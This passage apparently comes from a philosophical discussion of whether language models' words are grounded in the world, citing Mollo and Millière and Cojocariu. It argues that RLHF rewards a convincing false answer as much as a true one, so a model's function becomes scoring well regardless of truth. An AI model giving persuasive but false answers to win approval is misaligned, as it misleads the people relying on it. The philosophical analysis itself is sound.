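In the final version of their paper (February 2026), Mollo and Millière still hold that language models can meet both conditions without senses or a body. In May, Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agreed that the only kind of grounding that matters here is a direct connection to things in the world, but argued that the problem remains unsolved.

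The argument from human feedback has the same difficulty as the gosling's predictor. The reward depends on what a second model predicts people will prefer, so a false answer that people find convincing gets as much reward as a true one. If functions come from whatever strengthened the language model's connections, the model's function is to produce answers that score well, whether or not they are true. Mollo and Millière could reply that the developers chose this training partly to make the model truthful, but then the model's content would depend on other people's purposes, just as a thermometer's function depends on its makers' aims.
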